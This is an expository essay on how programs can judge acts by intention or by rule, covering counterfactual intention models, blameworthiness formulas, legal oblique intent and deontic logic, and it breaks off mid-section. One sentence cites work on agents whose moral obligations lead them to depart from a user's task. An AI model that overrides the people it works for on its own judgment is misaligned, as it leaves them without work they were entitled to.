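# Judging actions by intention and by rule in computational agents, and combining the two

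## What is it to judge an act by its intention or by a rule?

One way to judge an act is to work out what the agent, meaning the person or program that acted, was trying to bring about. Another is to check whether the act broke a rule that applied to the agent at the time. Parents, employers and courts use both tests, often without separating them, because the answers usually match. Anyone who writes a program to judge conduct has to separate them because they need different inputs. The intention test needs a model of the agent's aim, while the rule test needs a set of rules and a description of the act.

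Programs like this belong to machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and one another. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 systems that researchers had built or specified in enough detail to build.

In a hypothetical hospital, the only rule is that staff may not open a patient record without authorisation. Four things can happen.

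| Case | What the nurse does | Rule test | Intention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens an authorised record to treat the patient | Pass | Pass |
| B | Opens an unauthorised record to check for an allergy in an emergency | Fail | Pass |
| C | Opens an authorised record to find gossip to sell | Pass | Fail |
| D | Opens an unauthorised record to find gossip | Fail | Fail |

The tests agree about A and D but disagree about B and C, even when both are applied correctly. A hospital that audits only its access log will catch B and D but miss C. If it could somehow audit only aims instead, it would catch C and D but not B.

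However, the last column depends on an assumption about which aims are bad. The nurse's intention to find gossip is a fact about her, and we can judge her act by it only if we also hold that selling patients' secrets is a bad aim. The rule test is also incomplete, because an act can pass it by following a rule that nobody should have made.

### Intention and its neighbours

An agent's intentions are the outcomes it acts to bring about, either as ends or as means to those ends. The nurse in case C intends both to find gossip, her means, and to get paid, her end.

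A person can want to do something without intending to do it. The nurse in case A may badly want to read a celebrity's file but never touch it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that even an agent's strongest desire can fall short of an intention, because it need not include a commitment to act. An intention controls the agent's conduct, tends to stay settled, and leads the agent to think about how to carry it out.

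Ordinary speakers make much the same distinction. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, gave students sentences with the verb missing. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94% chose a word for desire, such as "want". When the speaker was the one coming back, 82% chose a word for intention, such as "intend" or "plan". It seems that people can want anything but intend only their own actions. The students also treated desires as inputs to a decision and intentions as its results. For a woman's purchase of risky stock, 89% picked an intention verb when the purchase followed from her need for money, but only 30% did when she was still worrying about losing money.

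Foresight is harder to distinguish from intention. Suppose someone takes a job pumping water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping for the wages. He foresees that the household will fall ill, but he does not pump in order to make them ill, and he would be paid just as much if they stayed healthy. Their illness is a side effect, an outcome he foresees but does not aim at. The word "intentionally" can cover side effects too. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the man poisons the household intentionally even though he never intended the harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people called a side effect intentional when it damaged the environment but not when it helped. So a researcher who asks volunteers "did she do it intentionally?" is not measuring intention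 in the narrow sense.

The standard example of a foreseen death is the switch case. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The bystander who throws the switch intends to save the five and foresees the death of the one, but that death plays no part in saving them. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, includes versions of this case in which the agent can throw a switch or push someone.

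Motive is the concept close to intention that lawyers worry about most. The legal-software company Alexi, in *criminal law the difference between motive and intent*, quotes a 1979 judgment in which Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada tied intent to using "particular means to produce a particular result" and described motive as "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will". On the orthodox view, motive has no bearing on whether someone is guilty. Kaufman (2003), in *Motive, Intention, and Morality in the Criminal Law*, defends that view, with an exception for crimes whose definition mentions motive, such as hate crimes. Guver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, thinks the orthodox view is mistaken. He defines motives as an agent's "focal desires", the ones whose satisfaction completes what the agent set out to do.

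The boundary between intention and motive matters for case C. An intention covers ends as well as means, so getting the money is part of the nurse's intention. Her motive is whatever made her want the money, perhaps greed or unpaid rent. A court might well treat her wish for money as a motive and ignore it, but a program that did the same would discard part of what the intention test needs.

### May she do it, and how much is she to blame?

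When people ask whether something was wrong, they may be asking about permissibility, which is whether the act may be done, or about blame, which is a judgement of the agent for having done it. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, uses this distinction to organise the psychological evidence. People typically judge permissibility before an intentional act takes place, and mostly from a description of the act. For blame they consider much more: what happened, whether the agent caused it, whether she meant to, why, and whether she could and should have prevented it, which is why they can blame someone even for an accident.

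A judgement of wrongness sits between the two and marks an intentional act as a violation. In an experiment that Malle describes, 65% of participants said that throwing the switch was permissible, while 49% of those asked the other question called it morally wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", the second figure should have been about 35%. Other studies found hardly any difference between ratings of "wrong", "impermissible" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that their design hid the difference, because they asked about acts already done and used sliding scales for judgements that people treat as yes-or-no. That is plausible, but nobody had yet run the full comparison he calls for. There is better evidence that blame differs from the other judgements, in that it shifts more with how things turn out.

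Philosophers dispute whether intention bears on permissibility at all, and case C falls within that dispute. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, holds that people confuse the question of whether an act may be done with the question of whether the agent decided well in doing it. He uses this distinction against the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act but not as its aim or its means. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the idea with a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does so for a rotten reason, purely to get publicity.

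The nurse in case C differs somewhat from the tyrant. Scanlon grants that an intention can matter indirectly to whether an act is permissible, because it can help us predict what will follow. A nurse who opens a file in order to sell its contents is likely to sell them, whereas the tyrant's vanity gives us no reason to expect such harm to the man he spares.

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, raises a stronger objection. Suppose that, only to humiliate you, I truthfully tell your friends in front of you that judges threw you out of a talent contest in disgust. My aim seems to be part of what the act is, and saying that I was humiliating you already explains what is wrong with it. Scanlon could reply that a deeper principle explains the wrong, such as a ban on exploiting people's vulnerability, but Lillehammer sees no need for one. If he is right, there are at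 least some acts whose permissibility we cannot check without knowing their aim. This gives a designer a practical reason to keep the outputs separate, because returning a single score for case C assumes an answer to this dispute, probably without the program's author noticing.

### What puts a rule in force

A rule in force is a prohibition, obligation or permission that applies to the agent in its current situation. Computer scientists usually call it a norm. It need not be written down. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, counts queuing in public among norms, alongside traffic law and ethical demands such as fairness. Voiklis and Malle give a criterion for unwritten norms, which requires that enough people in the community follow the instruction and that enough of them expect and demand it of one another. A written rule may not apply yet or may have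 lapsed, so the review *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists an activation condition and an expiration condition among the properties of a norm, along with its rewards and punishments.

Whether an act breaks a rule depends on the rule's exceptions as well as its conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the notation F(p|q) for "p is forbidden when q" and P(p|q) for a permission that works as an exception. The hospital's rule would then be F(open | not authorised). If the hospital adds P(open | emergency), the nurse in case B passes the rule test, though her act and her aim are unchanged. The notation also allows definitions, under which one thing counts as another. The hospital needs one to settle whether working on the patient's ward counts as being authorised.

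Rule-writers can also close the gap in case C by allowing staff to open records only for the patient's care. But applying that rule requires finding out why the nurse opened the file, so the rule test now includes part of the intention test. Much of criminal law has this form. As Kupfer and colleagues describe, it normally requires a guilty mind, *mens rea*, and punishes intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness and recklessness more than negligence. Other offences carry strict liability, under which a court can convict with little or no proof of what the accused had in mind. A nurse who mistypes a number and opens a stranger's record would be guilty under a strict version of the hospital's rule but innocent under a version that required intent.

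Dog-bite law has shifted in many places from judging owners by their state of mind to judging them by a rule. Many American and British jurisdictions used to excuse an owner for a dog's first bite, assuming the owner could not have known the dog was dangerous. Many have since made owners strictly liable from the first bite. Lawmakers and scholars' reasons for strict liability include that state of mind is hard to prove, that the evidence costs too much to gather when the penalty is a small fine, and that the burden should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. All of these reasons also apply to an automated judge whose only evidence is a log file.

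The rule test differs from deontological ethics, the family of moral theories built on duties. Kantians, for example, care about the will behind an act. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A Kantian would say John did wrong, even though he did not break a rule that only forbids false statements.

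### Counting results instead

Someone who judged only by results would clear John too, for a different reason: Sally got to work by the short route. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write down a formal version of this kind of judgement. The value of a course of action is

M = Σ γᵗ U(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world t steps after the start, U adds up the welfare of everyone affected (with extra terms for how pairs of them affect each other), and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later welfare count for less. Nothing in the formula stands for what the agent was aiming at or for a rule. Rules come in only as shortcuts for agents that lack the time or computing power to work out the sum.

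In the hospital cases, judging by results can give a different verdict from both tests. If the nurse in case D finds nothing worth selling and nobody ever learns that she looked, she has done no harm, yet she fails both tests. If the nurse in case A gives the correct treatment and the patient has a reaction that no one could have predicted, the result is bad, yet she passes both. Counting expected results instead of actual ones corrects the verdict on the nurse in case A, and it would also make the nurse in case D wrong if a sale was likely when she looked. But it still doesn't distinguish between an outcome a nurse aims at and one she merely foresees.

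People also let an act's results influence how they judge it. Kupfer and colleagues report that children of about three often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. Adults distracted by another task can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than they otherwise would. Anyone who uses human verdicts as the correct answers for either test has to allow for this influence.

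### Where the program stands

A program can judge others, as when software reads the hospital's access log and flags nurses. It can choose its own acts, as when an assistant must decide whether to open a record during an emergency. It can also be judged, as when a hospital board asks afterwards whether the assistant did wrong.

Tolmeijer and colleagues sort existing systems partly by the first two places, separating those that provide a judgement from those that select or carry out an action. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on language models that act, also treat moral judgement and moral behaviour separately. The places require different information. A judge sees what the nurse did and has to infer why, while a chooser may have a record of its own goals but has to predict the results of acting, and may face case B itself. *Moral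 Rebel Agents* (2026) discusses agents in that position, whose moral obligations can conflict with a user's task, and notes that moral frameworks may differ on when departing from the task is appropriate.

Alcaraz combines a learning agent and an adviser in one system. The agent is modelled on Pinocchio and will do anything that earns a reward. It is paired with an adviser modelled on Jiminy Cricket, which decides whether a norm applies by weighing the arguments of several stakeholders.

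When a program is being judged, the rule test applies more widely than the intention test. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, call an agent morally accountable for something if the agent is its source and it can be morally assessed. To be morally responsible as well, the agent must have had "the right intentional states". A hospital board can therefore apply the rule test to any software that opened a file, but the intention test only to software that has something that deserves to be called an intention.

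Computational work on the two tests has separate origins. Models of intention come from psychological research on how people infer one another's mental states. Malle and Knobe place their experiments in this line of research, which they trace to Fritz Heider's "naive psychology of action" of 1958 and to later work on "theory of mind", the set of concepts people use to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs, desires and intentions. Programs that check rules come from deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Alcaraz considers this approach transparent but finds that it often struggles in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. Some work combines the two approaches. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), norms such as "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" take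 their form from deontic and temporal logic, and agents infer them from evidence, much as a model of intention would infer a goal.

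## How can a program work out what someone intended?

A hospital's access log shows that a nurse opened a record, but not why. One way to find out is to consider whether she would still have opened it if it had lacked something she got from it. If the nurse in case C would not have opened the record without the gossip in it, she opened it for the gossip; otherwise, the gossip was incidental.

A program can infer intention with a counterfactual test, which checks what an agent would have done had one thing been different. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) turned this test into a procedure that a computer can run. The main aim was to separate what an agent intends from the side effects she merely foresees, which is hard to do in some other formal approaches. Logicians often model intention with the same formal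 tools they use for knowledge and belief, and this can imply that anyone who intends an act also intends whatever necessarily follows from it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls this a more serious problem for intention than for belief, because a person can know that her act has some necessary consequence and still not intend it.

### Removing an outcome and planning again

The procedure starts from an influence diagram, a graph of an agent's choices, the events they affect and the value the agent puts on the results. For the switch case, the diagram begins with the choice of whether to throw the switch. That choice determines which track the trolley takes, which determines who is hit, which determines who dies. The values at the bottom of the diagram are +5 for the survival of the five and −1 for the death of the one.

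1. Find the best policy, meaning the plan with the highest expected value. Throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If we count doing nothing as 0, the agent throws it.
2. Find the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and taking the largest product. Here only one outcome is possible: the five live and the one dies.
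3. Remove part of that outcome from the diagram and plan again. Without the death of the one, throwing the switch is worth 5 and the agent still throws it, so the death is a side effect. Without the survival of the five, throwing it is worth −1 and she leaves it alone, so she intends to save them.
4. Keep only the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the policy. Otherwise a modeller could make any side effect look intended by removing it together with something that mattered.

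The model also charges a small cost for throwing any switch, so that an agent with nothing to gain does nothing.

The small penalty for throwing the switch matters on the loop track, a variant in which the side track curves back to the main line. A man is standing on the loop, and the trolley would go on to kill the five if hitting him didn't stop it. If we remove his death from the diagram, the agent still throws the switch, so she doesn't intend to kill him. If we remove the collision, the five die whatever she does and the penalty leaves her no reason to throw the switch, so she does intend to hit him. In earlier experiments, people judged throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than in the switch case, although the same number of people live and die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intention to hit the man explains the difference.

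The test also works on plans with several steps. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch further along can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. The model works out the agent's whole plan, in which she throws both switches and nobody dies, whereas someone who saw only the first switch thrown might think she was sacrificing five people to save one. She intends to save the one, since otherwise she would have left the first switch alone, and the five, since otherwise she would not have thrown the second.

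However, Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the instruction to remove an event ambiguous when that event causes others. Ashton replaces it with a clearer one: forbid the event from turning out as the agent foresaw, let everything it affects adjust, and then plan again. The new instruction gives the same answers in the cases above.

### Inferring values from an act

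So far we have assumed that the program knows what the agent values. An observer usually doesn't, and has to work backwards from what the agent did. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) puts the general principle well: any model that predicts choices from a person's values can be turned round to infer the values from the choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule:

P(intention, desires, norm | act) ∝ P(act | intention) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(desires, norm)

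The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the norm is the one the agent follows about whose lives count for more. The last term, P(desires, norm), is the observer's prior, or what he believed about such people before seeing the act.

The program estimates an agent's intentions by random sampling. It draws a simulated agent from the prior, works out what the simulated agent would do, and keeps it only if that action matches what the real agent did. After many rounds, the intentions, desires and norms of the simulated agents it has kept are its estimate of the real agent's.

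Suppose that a bystander diverts the trolley away from one stranger and towards two. Someone who wished everyone well and valued all lives equally would have left the switch alone, so the program will suspect that the bystander wanted the two dead. Now suppose that the person she saves is her brother. The model allows for a norm of valuing loved ones more. On the values that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues settled on, there is a 55% prior chance that an agent follows this norm, and if she does, her brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. It is then easy to explain her act without supposing any ill will. If we leave out the random noise that the model adds to agents' values, every made-up agent who throws the switch for a stranger wants the two dead, compared with about 17% of those who throw it for a brother. (The noise narrows this gap, because it lets a well-meaning agent misjudge.)

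If the brother is instead on the side track and two strangers are on the main track, the agent's intention is harder to infer. An agent who throws the switch may believe that all lives count equally, or she may have been waiting for a chance to kill her brother. Both explanations fit her action, so the observer has to use a prior to choose between them.

### How well does the model fit human judgements?

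Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues went on to predict whether people would find an act permissible. Their formula is a weighted sum:

permissibility = 0.8 × (score for intention) + 0.2 × (score for lives)

The intention score falls as it becomes more likely that the agent meant harm. It is about 0.89 if she certainly meant no harm and 0.20 if there is an even chance that she did. The lives score depends on how many more people the act saves than it kills. It is 0.77 when she saves five and kills one, and 0.23 when she saves one and kills five. The difference in lives between those two cases can change the total score by only about 0.1, while intention can change it by about 0.7.

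The formula combines intention with results, not with rules. In the model, "norm" means a setting of the agent's values. The model doesn't check whether any rule forbade her to touch the switch, so a trespasser and a railway signaller would get the same score.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them stories in which a man called Hank threw the switch. The stories used 11 track layouts, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to avoid killing those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

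People found the act more permissible the more lives it saved and the fewer it took. They were always more willing to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They most strongly suspected that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the averaged answers at R = 0.97, and a version with three of its five free parameters reached R = 0.95.

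This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only 39 averages to fit, 11 for each yes-or-no question and six for the slider. The model has five free parameters and four more numbers that set the shape of the two scores. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on answers kept out of the fitting, and averaging hides how much people disagreed. Most of the averages also rise or fall with the number of lives saved, so a cruder model might have correlated with them quite well.

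I find another limitation more serious: all 11 layouts had the same shape as the switch case.

The agent did not need to hit anyone to save the others in any of them. The experiment therefore tested whether people infer an agent's values from her choices in roughly the way the model does, and it gives good evidence that they do. It hardly tested the counterfactual step that separates means from side effects. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on the loop track for evidence about that step, and there they checked only that the model's prediction was in the same direction as published results.

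### When an agent has more than one reason

The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons and either would have been enough. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both of them dead, but he would still plant the bomb if it were going to kill only one of them, so on the simple test he intends neither death.

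Their repair changes the question slightly. Instead of removing an outcome, we guarantee it, by fixing it at the value the act would have given it. Then we ask whether the agent would be at least as well off doing something else. In symbols, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if there is a set O′ that contains O and satisfies

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as *a* would leave it),

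where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability, and the maximum runs over the alternative acts a′ in a chosen reference set.

The superset O′ handles Louis's case. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant a bomb and risk prison, so he intends each of them. A minimality condition keeps the superset from growing too large by requiring that no smaller part of O′ be enough on its own to remove the reason for acting. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, guaranteeing that death is enough to make the bomb pointless, so he does not intend Sibella's death.

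The reference set is the list of acts we compare with the one the agent chose. Including every alternative in it gives odd results. Daniel, a philanthropist, is choosing between two programmes. Programme 1 funds 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 funds 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 to him and programme 2 is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, so he picks programme 1. The table shows what each alternative would be worth if some of programme 1's results were guaranteed. A value of 8 or more means he no longer needs programme 1.

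| Guaranteed result | Programme 2 instead | Nothing instead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

If the alternative is programme 2, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him give up programme 1, so he intends only the schools. If the alternative is doing nothing, he gives up programme 1 only if both results are guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and recommend comparing with a default act, such as doing nothing, when there is a natural one.

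Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes compare an act with more than the default. In another of their examples, someone can save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or save George, which won't. He cares about the shoes slightly more than about one extra life, so he saves George. Comparing his act with doing nothing shows only that he intends to save George. We have to compare it with saving Tom and Jim to see that he also intends to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the reference set may include whatever society regards as the moral choice. So someone who applies their intention test may first have to decide what the agent ought to have done, which is the kind of question the rule test was supposed to answer.

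Once we know what an agent is trying to affect, a further condition says that the result he intends is the best one he thinks possible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the result he intends is a cure, even if the patient dies. The same condition implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a better word.

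The verdict also depends on which events the modeller separates. On the loop track, the agent intends only for the trolley to hit the man if the collision and his death are two variables, but intends his death if they are one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate for an agent who can't imagine the trolley hitting him without killing him. That seems reasonable, but it means two competent programmers could reach opposite verdicts about the same act.

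The definition can give the wrong answer with the obvious model of a situation. A student studies because she wants good grades and a job, and the grades will get her the job. Intuitively she intends both, but under the definition she intends only the grades, because guaranteeing them also guarantees the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the intuitive answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the pleasure of good grades from their usefulness. But it is hard to see how a program could work out that it needed this variable unless someone had already noticed that the answer was wrong.

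Working out intentions this way could be slow, because the program may have to search through many sets of outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. The problem is manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, which they think is normal in practice.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still describes consensus on a formal definition of intention in AI as an open problem. But the idea of guaranteeing an outcome has spread. A 2024 definition by Ward and colleagues, summarised in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), applies it to the policies of AI systems.

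### Blame as a separate number

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely the agent made the bad outcome than some alternative act would have. They write this difference as δ and count it as zero if the alternative was no better. They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

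N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a judge who thinks cost is a poor excuse will choose a large N. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If she pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. She doesn't pull it. Her blameworthiness for the five deaths is 0, because she could not have prevented them. For the sixth, it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost. If pulling it has a cost of 5 and N is 10, it is 0.4. If an agent can save someone only by giving up her own life, her blameworthiness for not doing so can be close to 0.

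The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may honestly believe it is safe, and a drunk driver may honestly expect to get home without an accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the beliefs he should have had.

Intention doesn't appear in the formula. The bystander in the switch case is fully blameworthy for the one death, although she never intended it. The formula can also assign no blame for an intended death. Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him, while Black waits, ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones chose, and Jones's blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, which many people will find absurd, but point out that in realistic cases no such backup plan is certain,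 so some blame remains.

People consider intention when they blame someone, as Malle describes, so a program should not use this number alone to predict human blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the number as one component of moral responsibility, alongside intention and causation.

### What the law would add

Courts worry about defendants who say that the harm was only a side effect. Suppose the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He would be happy for the passengers to survive, but he knows that they will die if the bomb explodes. Ashton applies both counterfactual definitions to this case. The owner would have the same reasons for planting the bomb whether the deaths were ruled out or guaranteed, so under both definitions he intends to collect the money but doesn't intend to kill anyone.

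Lawyers call his attitude to the deaths oblique intent, meaning that the law treats a nearly certain side effect as intended. In England and Wales, a jury may find that he intended to kill if death was a "virtual certainty" and he appreciated that it was. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, a person acts knowingly when he is aware that a result is "practically certain".

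Ashton turns this into a threshold, C, between 0 and 1. An agent who intends one outcome obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of these probabilities is greater than C:

- the probability of the side effect, given the act;
- the probability of the side effect, given that the intended outcome happens.

The second probability covers cases where the bomber's plan is likely to fail. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The probability that the passengers die, given that he plants it, is then at most 0.015, far from a virtual certainty. But if he achieves his aim, the plane has exploded and the passengers are dead. Without the second condition, he could avoid a finding of intent by choosing a less reliable bomb.

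This test is easier to run than the counterfactual ones because it needs only probabilities. The program doesn't need to know how the owner values money or lives, although it does have to establish that he intended something else. Someone also has to choose C, because "virtual certainty" doesn't specify a number.

Oblique intent also covers people whom most of us would excuse. The bystander in the switch case is virtually certain that the one will die, so she obliquely intends his death. Likewise, a surgeon who knows that a lifesaving operation will injure the patient at least obliquely intends the injury. Ashton replies that the law excuses such people by other means, such as the defence of necessity, and that a theory of intent should not settle blame on its own. A program that used the law's concept of oblique intent without its excuses would judge these people far too harshly.

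In a companion paper, Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out what a legal-style definition needs more generally. The agent must be able to choose its actions, predict their results with its own model of cause and effect, make plans, and prefer some states of the world to others. The definition must then satisfy twelve requirements, several of which the counterfactual tests don't guarantee:

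- An agent who intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.
- A result can be intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to hit his target, however poor his chances.
- Success doesn't matter. A bomber whose bomb turns out to be a dud had the same intention as one whose bomb explodes.
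- What counts is what the agent foresaw when it acted, not what a reasonable person would have foreseen or what the agent learned later.

Ashton's definition of direct intent, the strongest kind, requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it and aimed at it. But the agent counts as aiming at the result if it either wanted the result or passed over another act that was less likely to cause it. The plane's owner could have gone shopping, which would have killed nobody. Read literally, the definition implies that he directly intended the deaths, and that the bystander directly intended the death of the one. Ashton defends the clause about other acts as a reflection of what courts do when they can't tell what a defendant wanted. That may be true, but the clause removes the distinction between aims and side effects that the definitions are meant to capture.

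### What the program has to know

To run the counterfactual test, a program needs the agent's beliefs, her values and a model of what causes what. It can't get any of these directly from a record of past behaviour. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Correlations are enough to predict that nurses who open celebrities' files often leak them. To predict what would happen if the hospital locked those files, we need to know what causes what. To say whether this nurse, who did open the file, would have opened it if it had been empty, we need the equations that link each event to its causes.

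Values are at least as difficult. Ashton objects that both counterfactual definitions assume that we know the agent's utility function and that she maximises it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version also needs values for situations that make no sense. To apply it to the plane, we have to say how much the owner would enjoy an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded.

People manage with much less information, apparently because they start by assuming that others mean well. In *Presumed Innocent?*, a set of experiments from 2018, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie point out that the switch case fits two opposite explanations. The bystander may have wanted to save the five and accepted the death of the one, or she may have wanted to kill the one and not minded saving the five. When they told participants nothing about her aim, 98.3% said that she threw the switch to save the five, compared with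 98.1% of those who had been told that this was her aim.

To test whether participants were just reasoning that a murderer would have let the five die, Levine and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that the agent saved one person and killed five. Still, 94.7% said that he acted to save the one. Preschool children make similar judgments. In one story, a girl puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's. When asked, 66% of the preschoolers said that she did not make that child sad on purpose. Only 14% said this when the story stated that she meant to.

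The presumption can be overturned, as the children's answers show, but not easily. When Levine and colleagues told adults that the bystander wanted to kill the one person, about a third still said that she acted to save the five.

These results also give reason to question the weights in the 2015 model. When the agent saved five and killed one, 71.7% of people called the act permissible. When he saved one and killed five, only 29.8% did, although nearly everyone still credited him with a good aim. Using Levine and colleagues' figures for intention, the formula of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predicts that permissibility should fall by about 13 percentage points, but it fell by 42. Part of the gap may come from how Levine and colleagues asked about intention, since participants had to choose between saving and killing and could not answer "both". But lives may also count for much more than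 the 20% that the model gives them.

A program that presumes good intentions can decide cases that the evidence leaves open, and it will probably be right most times a nurse opens a file. But it will also tend to clear the nurse in case C, because her only visible act is one that her honest colleagues perform every day.

### Inferring aims in everyday situations

Until recently, researchers who tested such models had to list the agent's options by hand. That is easy for a trolley problem, but in ordinary life we have to work out what else someone could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the options. Participants read short stories about pairs of people. In one, two people at a food truck either bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or walk away. The language model suggests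 other things the pair might have done and scores every option for how well it satisfies their wants, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A Bayesian model then works backwards from what they did, much as the 2015 model did.

The new element is a cost for awkwardness, which shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

where γ sets how quickly it shrinks. This explains why sharing a burrito is better evidence of hunger between coworkers than between lovers. It also explains why people read less intimacy into a shared burrito if the nearest knife is far away.

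Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. They fitted the model to all the stories but one, predicted the answers for the remaining story, and repeated this for each story. The predictions correlated with people's average judgements at about 0.99 in each of their three studies, close to the highest the noise in the data allowed. Weights estimated from the food stories also gave accurate predictions (a correlation of 0.977) for stories about things like sharing a towel or confiding a secret. This is much stronger evidence than the 2015 fit, although the correlations again use averages, and Chen and colleagues added one refinement to the model after the fact.

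The model infers what people want, what stood in their way and how close their relationship is, but not their intentions in the sense used here. For example, two coworkers who share a burrito because they have no knife foresee that they will swap saliva, but the model doesn't label that as a side effect. It does supply much of what the counterfactual test needs, including a plausible list of alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left to the modeller.

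Other researchers are also moving away from fixed lists. Many systems that recognise intentions from video choose from a small set of labels. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system that instead proposes candidate goals in ordinary language and then selects among them. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tests language models on two similar steps, forming a hypothesis about why someone acted and then reasoning about what follows from it.

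All of these methods work best when the agent's behaviour makes sense given her goals. The standard ways of inferring goals from behaviour assume that the agent acts optimally, or at least that her mistakes follow a simple random pattern. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. If such an agent opened the wrong patient's file by mistake, a program that assumed competent planning could wrongly infer that the agent intended to open it.

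## How does a program represent the rules in force?

To apply a hospital's rule, a program must work out whether the rule covers a particular nurse, what she should do if she has already broken it, and which rule takes priority when two conflict. Rules look easier to handle than intentions because the hospital can write them down, but storing the text doesn't settle these questions.

The basic notation comes from standard deontic logic, the most studied system of its kind. It has one operator, O, and O p means "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the other two operators from it:

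- forbidden: F p = O ¬p (it is obligatory that not p)
- permitted: P p = ¬O ¬p (it is not obligatory that not p)

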